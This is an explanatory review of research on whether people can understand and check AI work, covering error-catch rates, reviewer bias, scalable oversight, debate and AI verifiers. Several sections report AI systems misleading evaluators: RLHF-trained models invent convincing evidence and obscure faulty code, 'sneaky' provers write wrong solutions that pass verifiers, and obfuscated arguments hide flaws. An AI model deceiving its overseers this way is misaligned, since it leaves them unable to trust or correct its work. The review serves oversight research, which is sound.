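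A report's difficulty is the number of interacting rules in its ecosystem, which the researchers set in advance at between 2 and 32. If they called a report difficult because people failed on it, it would be circular to then say that people failed because the report was difficult.

The test has 200 participants, 40 at each level of difficulty. A random half of each group read the report for an hour and keep it during the test. The other half, the control group, get only a list of the species. Everyone answers 20 questions without AI. The last column shows the score of a second AI model that reads the same report.

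| Interacting rules | People without the report | People with the report | Share of possible gain | Second AI with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 96% | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 55% | 91% | 80% | 99% |
| 8 | 52% | 76% | 50% | 98% |
| 16 | 50% | 56% | 12% | 97% |
| 32 | 50% | 51% | 2% | 58% |

The share of possible gain shows how much of the distance between the control group's score and a perfect score the readers covered:

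$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{with report} - \text{without report}}{100\% - \text{without report}}$$

With two rules, the control group gets 60% because people can often use common sense to predict what happens in a simple ecosystem. For example, if there are fewer foxes, there will probably be more rabbits. Without this group, the researchers would have credited the report with knowledge that people already had.

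The limit of comprehension is eight rules if the researchers set it at half the possible gain, and four if they set it at 80%. The 50% limit resembles a 50% time horizon, with the number of rules in place of working time. Someone who has to approve the AI's work might need the stricter 80% standard.

At 16 rules, the readers scored six points higher than the control group. Each group gave 400 answers, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to about seven points. The gap from chance could be even larger because answers from the same person tend to be right or wrong together. So the researchers can't be sure that the readers understood anything with 16 rules.

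The second AI's scores help explain why people failed. It got 97% at 16 rules, so the report contained what a reader needed, but people couldn't use it. At 32 rules it got only 58%, so that report may be wrong or incomplete, and people's 51% is weak evidence about the limits of human understanding.

The average of 76% at eight rules could also mean either that every reader half understood the report, or that half of them understood it completely and scored 100% while the others learned nothing and scored 52%, like the control group. In the second case, an organisation could solve the problem by choosing the people who passed. The researchers should therefore publish individual scores as well as the average.

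To test summaries, researchers ask each reader to write 150 words about the ecosystem, then give new participants the test with only that summary. Suppose the new participants score 82% at four rules, which is 60% of the possible gain. The readers achieved 80% of it, so the summaries conveyed about three quarters of the readers' advantage. If the new participants had done no better than the control group, the readers would have understood the report but failed to pass it on.

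The limit of eight rules applies only to these graduates, this kind of report and one hour of reading. Real research has more jargon and weaker evidence than a simulated ecosystem, so the limit might be lower for reports on real research. The researchers could repeat the test with a full day of reading. If the limit rose to 16 rules, an organisation could help its staff understand more by giving them more time. If it stayed at eight, the AI would have to write simpler reports, or the staff would have to check its work without fully understanding it.

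## How to test whether people can catch mistakes

Whether someone notices a mistake in an AI's report doesn't depend only on how well they understand it. To find out how often people catch mistakes, testers mix outputs they know to be sound with outputs they know to be flawed, and ask evaluators to accept or reject each one without AI help. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that an evaluator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they reject. Testers also record how confident evaluators are and how long they take.

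### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes to a company's software and 50 of them contain a bug. A reviewer who accepts every change without reading it is right about 950 of them, so their accuracy is 95%.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught | Sound changes rejected | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
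| Reads carefully | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 80% | 10% | 89.5% |
| Tosses a coin | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 50 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The careful reviewer has lower accuracy than the one who reads nothing, but is far more useful. Only 10 (1.2%) of the 865 changes this reviewer accepts contain a bug, compared with 5% if nobody checks. The reviewer also raises 95 false alarms, which somebody has to look at again.

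Testers can stop the lazy reviewer from scoring well by making half of the outputs flawed, but accuracy still doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer makes. On such a test, a reviewer who catches 95% of the bugs and rejects 45% of the sound changes has an accuracy of 75%. A reviewer who catches 55% of the bugs and rejects 5% of the sound changes has the same accuracy but lets through nine times as many bugs.

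### Skill and strictness

Any reviewer can raise their catch rate by rejecting more. For this reason, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs from the amount of evidence the person wants before deciding. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the first of these, called sensitivity:

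$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(\text{catch rate}) - \Phi^{-1}(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The careful reviewer's sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and the coin-tosser's is zero.

If the careful reviewer becomes stricter but no more skilled, and now rejects 30% of the sound changes, the formula predicts a catch rate of about 94.5%. The reviewer would catch about 47 bugs instead of 40, but would raise 285 false alarms instead of 95, which is about 27 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught. Checking those extra false alarms is worthwhile if the software controls a pacemaker, but not if it only chooses the colour of a button.

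The formula gives no finite score when a reviewer catches every error, because $\Phi^{-1}(100\%)$ is infinite. This happens often in tests with only a few errors. The usual fix is to add half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

Confidence matters because people can ask for a second opinion when they are unsure. A reviewer who misses a bug may still prevent harm if they doubt the code, but not if they are certain it is correct. Time matters because a reviewer who needs a day to check an hour's work may as well do the work themselves.

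### People miss more when flaws are rare

A test with a realistic share of flaws needs many outputs. If 5% are flawed, 200 outputs contain about ten flawed ones, and a reviewer who catches seven of the ten could have a true catch rate from about 35% to 93%. Testers therefore often include a much larger share of flawed outputs than people would see at work, but this can change how people judge.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them and raised more false alarms. This was partly sensible, because the students knew the percentage in advance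 and a doubtful cell is more likely to be healthy when cancer is rare.

A majority vote among seven students didn't solve the problem. If each person is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to catch it, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

Epping and colleagues also ran an experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. Between these, people saw images with known answers and got feedback on them. When the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. A company might similarly keep its reviewers alert by slipping flawed outputs into their work and telling them afterwards. If half the outputs in a test are flawed, people will probably catch a higher share of the flaws than they would in a job where 5%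 are.

### Training an AI on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI, makes an AI's mistakes harder to catch. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

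In the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw an AI's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, 10 computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers for the reading task. For the programming task, an average of 34 automatic tests per program determined whether it was correct.

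The researchers report how many wrong outputs people accepted. Subtracting these figures from 100% gives the catch rates:

| Task and reward used in training | Catch rate before | Catch rate after | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 59.0% | 34.9% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 53.3% | 29.8% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
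| Programming, two simple tests as the reward | 70.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' answers, but people approved of them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

Were the evaluators less able to spot mistakes, or only more lenient? With the general reward model, about half of the AI's answers were right both before and after training. That allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, which fell from about 35% to 26%. So the evaluators did become more lenient, but they also became less able to tell right from wrong, since the gap between their catch rate and false-alarm rate shrank from about 18 points to 4. (The estimate is rough because the catch rates come only from questions that the AI got wrong both times.)

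After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators kept up their effort, spending an average of 558 seconds with the trained model in the programming task, compared with 540 before training.

A later re-examination, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The researchers' code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became impossible to answer from the text, and the reward models didn't see the passages at all. An AI in this position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding convincing. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

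The re-examiners repeated the training for one of the three settings, the general reward model, with full passages and a newer language model. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they found no sign that it was earning rewards with bad answers. Wen told them that the limited information was deliberate, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

The re-examiners didn't repeat the human part of the study, which remains good evidence that people in a hurry accept many wrong answers from a persuasive AI. The study is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such an AI, although the re-examiners think the risk is real.

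### Training an AI to be easy to check

Changing how a model is trained might make its mistakes easier to catch. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became more accurate, but also longer and stranger, until they were mostly unintelligible.

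They then trained a strong model against a much weaker verifier model, which had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power. The strong model was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest tricks.

To test whether this also helped people, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions, spending at most 45 seconds on each, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and never learned which judgments were right. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments.

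OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when judging less optimised ones. After the two-role training, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as those of the original model. But this training raised the AI's own accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax.

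People found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this result is much less certain. It comes from a pilot in which 10 people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Practice would normally improve judgment, so tiredness is the more likely alternative explanation for the decline.

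Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the tax by having one model learn only to solve problems while a second rewrites its solutions in a form that is easy to check. This could preserve accuracy, but evaluators would be judging the rewritten solution, so they would also need to know that the rewriting doesn't hide mistakes in the original.

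### Eight disputed successes

A test of evaluators is only as reliable as the testers' knowledge of which outputs are flawed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the labels in AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 runs in which AI agents attempted tasks on websites. Human experts had labelled each run and agreed with one another 89% of the time. But when an expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs labelled successful, the expert judged 8 of them to be failures.

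In one of the eight, the AI had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It instead opened an advertisement for a spring mattress whose picture was a phone screenshot. An annotator could easily miss that difference.

The 27% that Rosset and colleagues call a false positive rate is the share of *accepted* runs that were flawed. It doesn't measure what share of all flawed runs the annotators caught. Suppose the annotators missed 8 flawed runs. If they correctly rejected 72 others, they caught 90% of the flawed runs. If they correctly rejected only 8 others, they caught half.

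The figure is also uncertain. With only 30 runs, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. One expert made the new judgments, using the team's own definition of success, so some of the eight may be disagreements about the rules rather than mistakes. The expert also reviewed only runs labeled successes, and so couldn't find good runs that the annotators had wrongly rejected.

Still, this many errors would make a test unreliable. If testers used these 30 runs as their sound examples, and the expert was right about all eight, an evaluator who judged every run correctly would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 27%.

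### How experts do

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both rates for people checking an AI's judgments of teaching videos. Twelve people with a university degree and teaching experience scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, and then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

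The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often. The conditions were fairly favorable, because the experts had already scored every video themselves and were told to check the AI's scores rather than copy them. However, people can reasonably disagree about how well a video is paced, so some experts may not have considered a planted score a mistake.

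In programming, *Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. Participants readily noticed defects that made the automatic checks fail, but often missed defects that passed them, while feeling confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Participants fixed a defect that passed the checks in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the extra alertness after a failure seems to fade quickly.

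Data from ordinary work usually can't show what share of mistakes people catch. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers accepted less than 44% of the code an AI offered them. Three quarters said they read every line, and developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Without an independent assessment of each piece of code, we can't tell how much bad code these seemingly demanding reviewers accepted or how much good code they rejected.

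Checking only flagged outputs doesn't give a catch rate either. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts reviewed 29 AI-written proofs that an AI judge had marked as wrong, and confirmed 26 of the errors. About 90% of the flags were therefore right, but this doesn't show how many errors went unflagged. To estimate that, experts have to check unflagged proofs too. In this study they checked a random sample from one group, the proofs classed as taking a genuinely different route from the human version.

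A proper test for proofs needs a collection of AI-written proofs with reliable verdicts, which takes many hours of expert work to build. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 graders with PhD-level training, who spent more than 1,000 hours on the work. Where possible, two graders assessed each proof independently, and a third settled disagreements. Disagreements are common: in *IMProofBench* (2025), when several people graded the same AI solutions on a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one point in 89.6%. They agreed more about whether a solution worked than about what was wrong with it.

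Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) could decline to grade a proof that was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow. This makes the remaining verdicts more reliable, but it can exclude the proofs whose errors people are most likely to miss. A test of evaluators should report such refusals separately, because someone who says "I can't tell" about a flawed proof has neither caught the flaw nor approved the proof.

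### Planted errors and natural ones

In principle, testers who plant errors know which answers are wrong. But Dong and colleagues had to discard 8 of the 34 wrong scores they planted, because either the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score or viewers couldn't have recognised the error from the video alone.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Suppose a tester changes the number of patients in a medical report from 240 to 420. A careful reader can notice that the percentages no longer match it. If an AI instead misreads the number at the start and calculates everything from it, the report will be consistent even though it is wrong. Requiring errors to be large and easy to confirm, as Dong and colleagues did, probably makes planted errors even easier to find.

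The kind of error matters too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People might do better or worse, but a test without omissions could easily overstate what any reviewer catches. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer could have scored very well by objecting to every sentence.

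Instead of planting errors, testers can use an AI's own mistakes, as Wen and colleagues did, or train an AI to make convincing ones, as Kirchner did for the sneaky role. They could also put planted and natural errors in the same test. If evaluators catch 80% of the planted errors but only 50% of the natural ones, a later test with only planted errors will probably overestimate how many natural errors they catch.

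When nobody knows how many natural errors a report contains, two independent reviewers can help estimate the number. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so their 15 errors are about half of all the errors in the report, which makes the total about 30. The two reviewers found 25 different errors, which leaves about five. This assumes that the errors are equally hard to find. If both reviewers overlook the same subtle ones, more than five will remain.

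### More time and more knowledge

The passages in Wen's reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. Reading one takes about a quarter of an hour, but the evaluators had three minutes, so they were skimming for evidence. Kirchner's contractors had even less time and nothing to write on. These limits may be realistic for paid raters who judge hundreds of outputs a day, but we can learn little from them about what a specialist could find in a week.

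More time doesn't guarantee that people will catch a mistake. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem went unnoticed for eleven years, even though readers were under no time pressure. Testers could measure how much time helps by giving different groups three minutes, half an hour or a day with the same outputs. If the catch rate keeps rising with more time, the deadline is the problem. If it levels off at, say, 60%, the evaluators probably lack the knowledge to find the rest.

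The main designs differ in how testers learn the truth:

| Design | Where the truth comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | The tester made the change | The errors may be unlike an AI's own |
| An AI's own errors, checked automatically | Tests or known answers | Only some kinds of work have an automatic check |
| An AI's own errors, checked by experts | Several experts and an adjudicator | It is expensive, and the experts may share blind spots |
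| Non-experts on questions that experts can settle | Experts, or people with more time | Experts may fail in different ways from non-experts |

The last design is the closest to the situation that worries people about advanced AI, in which the evaluator knows less than the system. Researchers call it sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. A tester might ask law students to check an AI's tax advice, then have experienced tax lawyers decide afterwards which advice was wrong. The errors are natural, and the students can take as long as they like. Studies without such an AI can use the same structure. In the blood-cell experiment, three specialists had supplied the answers that the students had to find.

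The students' catch rate doesn't directly predict how the tax lawyers would do with an AI that knows more tax law than they do. A student who misses an error because they don't know a rule can look the rule up, and testers can measure how much that helps. A lawyer checking an argument that no textbook covers can't do this, so the lawyers' catch rate could be lower than the students'.

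## When human evaluators stop adding information

Lawyers who check an AI's tax advice will catch fewer of its mistakes as its arguments get harder to follow. Their review stops helping once their catch rate falls to their false-alarm rate, meaning they reject flawed advice no more often than sound advice, even if they still catch many mistakes.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, and the reviewer's false-alarm rate stays at 10%:

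| Catch rate | Outputs accepted | Flawed ones among them | Flawed share of accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 30% | 890 | 35 | 3.9% |
| 10% | 900 | 45 | 5.0% |
| 4% | 903 | 48 | 5.3% |

With a 60% catch rate, review lowers the flawed share from 5% to about 2.3%. With a 10% catch rate it changes nothing. The reviewer rejects 100 outputs, of which 5 are flawed, and the company could have got the same result by throwing away 100 outputs at random. This breaking point is the same whether flaws are rare or common, because review changes the ratio of flawed to sound outputs by a fixed factor:

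$$\frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}} \text{ after review} = \frac{\text{flawed}}{\text{sound}} \text{ before review} \times \frac{1 - \text{catch rate}}{1 - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

When the two rates are equal, the factor is 1.

In practice, review stops being worthwhile earlier than that. If accepting a flawed output does ten times as much harm as discarding a sound one, the reviewer must catch at least 19% of the flaws, or 9.5 of them, to offset the 95 false alarms.

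Some evaluators have already come close to the point where their judgments add no information. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, people judging the AI trained with the general reward model rejected wrong answers barely more often than right ones. About half of that AI's answers were wrong, and so were about 49% of the answers people accepted.

### Choosing by approval

Human approval can do harm well before the breaking point if people use it to choose among outputs. Take the reviewer with the 60% catch rate. Suppose that 3% of the AI's drafts have flaws this reviewer always notices, and another 2% contain invented evidence, which the reviewer never notices and which makes a draft more convincing than a sound one. If the AI writes one draft at a time and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, review still lowers the flawed share to 2.3%. But if the AI writes ten drafts and the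 reviewer picks the most convincing, the pick is flawed whenever at least one of the ten contains invented evidence:

$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

That is more than three times the share of unreviewed drafts that are flawed, and with 50 drafts to choose from it would be 64%. The reviewer is as good at spotting flaws as before, but the invented evidence does harm by making flawed drafts look better than sound ones. If it only made them look as good, the pick would be flawed about 2% of the time.

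In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) saw this effect with an AI judge. An AI adviser argued for one of two answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The researchers generated several versions of each argument and had another model keep the one most likely to persuade the judge. The more versions the model chose from, the more often the adviser convinced the judge and the less accurate the judge became, because this selection helped advisers defending the wrong answer more. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half of the time, and a good AI that chose its own side would be right more often.

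Training on human approval also selects for whatever people approve of, but over many rounds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in this training a judge does more damage by accepting a bad answer, which teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, than by rejecting a good one, which only withholds a reward.

### The case that oversight must fail

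*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the human at the end of the chain ["fast becoming the weak link"]. 

The 2026 paper attributes this to AI outputs getting longer and more complex, while people under time pressure think no better than before. The general argument is that at some level of AI ability, human judges will do no better than chance. Judging work requires some understanding of the task, and AI systems are taking on tasks beyond human understanding while improving faster than people do. Consistent with this, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) found that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability between the overseen system and its weaker overseer grows.

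Judging a task doesn't always require understanding it, because checking is often easier than doing. Someone who can't tell two wines apart can still test whether a friend can, by repeatedly pouring one of them out of sight and asking which it is. A friend who is guessing has about one chance in a thousand of being right ten times in a row. Likewise, the people who confirmed the Riemann proof by computer didn't need to understand it.

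Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers the case in which a person checks an AI's claims. The reliability of the result depends on how often a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and how often the person performs the check wrongly. If these rates are 50% and 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 55% of the time and ten independent checks at most about 0.25% of the time. But the person will also make a mistake on at least one of the ten checks about 40% of the time, so a single failed check shouldn't be enough to reject a claim.

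The wine test shows that the friend can tell the wines apart, but not which wine is better. People often want an AI's advice about which option is better, and a lack of understanding matters more there. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an AI which notices every difference its evaluator notices can give the answers the evaluator expects, however persistent the questioning. An evaluator who notices more differences might expose the AI's lack of understanding, but no such evaluator may exist for the most advanced systems.

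### Dividing the work

A task that nobody can grasp as a whole may have parts that people can grasp. Suppose an AI designs a bridge, and each of the 200 calculations in its report goes to a different engineer. If each engineer has a 90% chance of catching an error, a report with one wrong calculation will probably be caught, however long it is. But if each engineer also has a 1% chance of flagging a correct calculation, 87% of sound reports will have something flagged. A second engineer can recheck whatever the first one flagged, so these false alarms mostly mean extra work.

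Flaws that aren't in any one part are harder to find. A bridge design can ignore the wind even if all 200 of its calculations are right. To notice what is missing, someone has to understand the whole bridge. An AI could also spread a bad argument over so many plausible steps that nobody can find the wrong one. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and theorists have designed forms of debate to make them less effective.

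### Where superhuman ability shows

People can also use results to judge work they don't understand. Manheim thinks this will often fail, and that we can measure superhuman ability mainly where systems compete or somebody can formally check the answers. He asks readers to imagine testing chess programs in 1970. Grandmasters could have graded the programs' moves, and their grades would have been useful for decades. But by the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won.

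Human graders weren't needed to measure progress in chess, because programs can play each other. Those games show that after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, programs took about a decade to get far ahead of the best people. A grandmaster playing one of them might not have been able to tell whether it was slightly or vastly better.

Medicine has no such contest. If an AI finds cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see it, the usual scoring counts this as a mistake. Somebody could check whether the patient falls ill a year later, but Manheim doubts that anyone will. If the AI recommends a treatment that looks wrong to every doctor, they will refuse to give it, so there will be no result to observe. Even self-driving cars, whose accidents are easy to count, have to obey the speed limit, so we don't learn whether they would be safer than people at much higher speeds.

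He may be too pessimistic about the scans. Hospitals keep both scans and later diagnoses, so researchers can check the AI's assessments years afterwards, even if they can't identify what it detected. Suppose radiologists cleared 100 patients whom the AI had flagged, and 30 of them had cancer within two years, compared with 1 in 100 of the other patients they cleared. The AI must have detected something. A randomised trial can similarly test a treatment that nobody understands, but someone first has to approve the trial even though the treatment looks wrong. With either method, the results come too late for decisions that people can't reverse.

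### Machines as checkers

When there is no formal proof to check and no result to wait for, another AI can review the work. In *TeamBench* (2026), AI verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that an automatic grader had failed, so they caught about 51% of it, well above the breaking point. They rejected less than 19% of the work the grader had passed. But in a separate comparison using one model, teams of AI agents scored 5.5 points higher without a verifier, so a verifier that can distinguish good work from bad may still lower a team's score.

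A checker doesn't always have to be more capable than the system it checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger model did, but on open-ended factual questions, a stronger checker helped. Models from different families probably make different mistakes, which helps one catch the other's errors, but they can also share some. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the quality of AI feedback is limited by how independent and valid its evidence is, and that learning without direct human supervision still needs outside anchors.

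### Can people keep up?

Using AI may make people worse at checking it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their expertise through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, although they had the information to catch the problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) raises the same worry and recommends deliberate training to maintain expertise.

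But people also get better tools as AI improves. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), 21 people did eight office tasks each, half of them with an AI assistant. Their work met 39.1% of the requirements without the assistant and 59.6% with it. In a second study covering more tasks, people with the assistant did worse than the best models working alone, partly because the assistant couldn't open some of the files. The paper doesn't show that people would have improved the best models' work.

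### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early test of assisted evaluation. Non-experts answered specialised exam questions, and questions about 5,000-word stories that they had only five minutes to consult. They could chat with an AI assistant that knew more than they did but often made mistakes:

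| Questions | People alone | Best result by the AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exams | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Long stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |

In one study, people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is what oversight of a stronger system requires. But the results come from only eight people. The study began with two groups of five, and the researchers dropped the best participant from each because both had beaten the AI without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman AI could do.

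In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others from four options. They would score 57% alone, as they did in the experiment. If they accepted the AI's answers instead of guessing, and the AI got 66% of those questions right, they would score about 80% without judging any of its answers. This strategy stops improving on the AI's own score once the AI knows everything the person knows.

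Recchia and colleagues then chose questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban that few people could answer. The 192 participants scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to an AI that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Participants who first read AI-written arguments for both answers did better when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

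More time didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking an AI's answers online, and scored 73% to 74%, against 75% for the AI. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, perhaps because when they found support for one of its claims, they took it as support for the conclusion. Ten other people who worked without AI also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

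### Debate

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope each AI will expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. They usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, whether or not it is correct.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates between people and between AIs, with human judges who couldn't read the story in question. Khan and colleagues also used human judges, alongside their AI ones. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used technical topics that most people know little about, with no hidden text:

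| Study | Debaters | What the human judges lacked | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | The story | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AIs | The story | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | AIs | The story | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues | AIs | Expertise | 49% | 58% |

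*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser, for people judging claims about COVID-19.

Judges in the story experiments lacked information, which debaters could supply by quoting the text. A judge of a superhuman AI might have all the information and still not understand it. The study by Carro and colleagues is closer to that situation, and its results are weaker. Judges' accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but it started low because the researchers had made sure that about half of the judges held a mistaken belief about the topic. Guessing at random would have given about 50%. The percentages fit 53 correct answers from 92 judges, which is too few to show that the judges did better than chance.

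One clear advantage of debate over a single adviser is that an opponent can make selection by approval helpful rather than dangerous, at least when both sides can quote a text that contains the answer. When Khan and colleagues selected the most persuasive arguments for both sides, their AI judge became more accurate, because the selection helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

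Elasky and colleagues tested debate with AI judges that could see the whole programming or logic problem. One AI proposed an answer and a second, the critic, agreed or disagreed. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, where it lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These two conditions may predict when debate helps, but five pairings are too few to establish this.

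### When a person improves on an AI checker

Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, as summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a way around this at Google DeepMind. They had people and an AI check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web and produced 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that agreed. The researchers then gave people the final say only on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower:

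| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the doubtful sentences, where they scored 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Letting them decide these sentences corrected about 30 verdicts, and giving them the AI's evidence raised that to about 67. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, which may have inflated the result. Some people in the last group had practiced in earlier rounds.

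Showing people more of the AI's work didn't help. Seeing its reasoning and verdict together made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. After more practice, people's unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations stopped helping. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate. Letting people decide the doubtful sentences still raised accuracy to 90.3%.

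This method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. The published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 errors left in the best result were on sentences where the AI was confident, so human judgments weren't used. If AI checkers keep improving, there may be few cases left where the AI is unsure and people do better.

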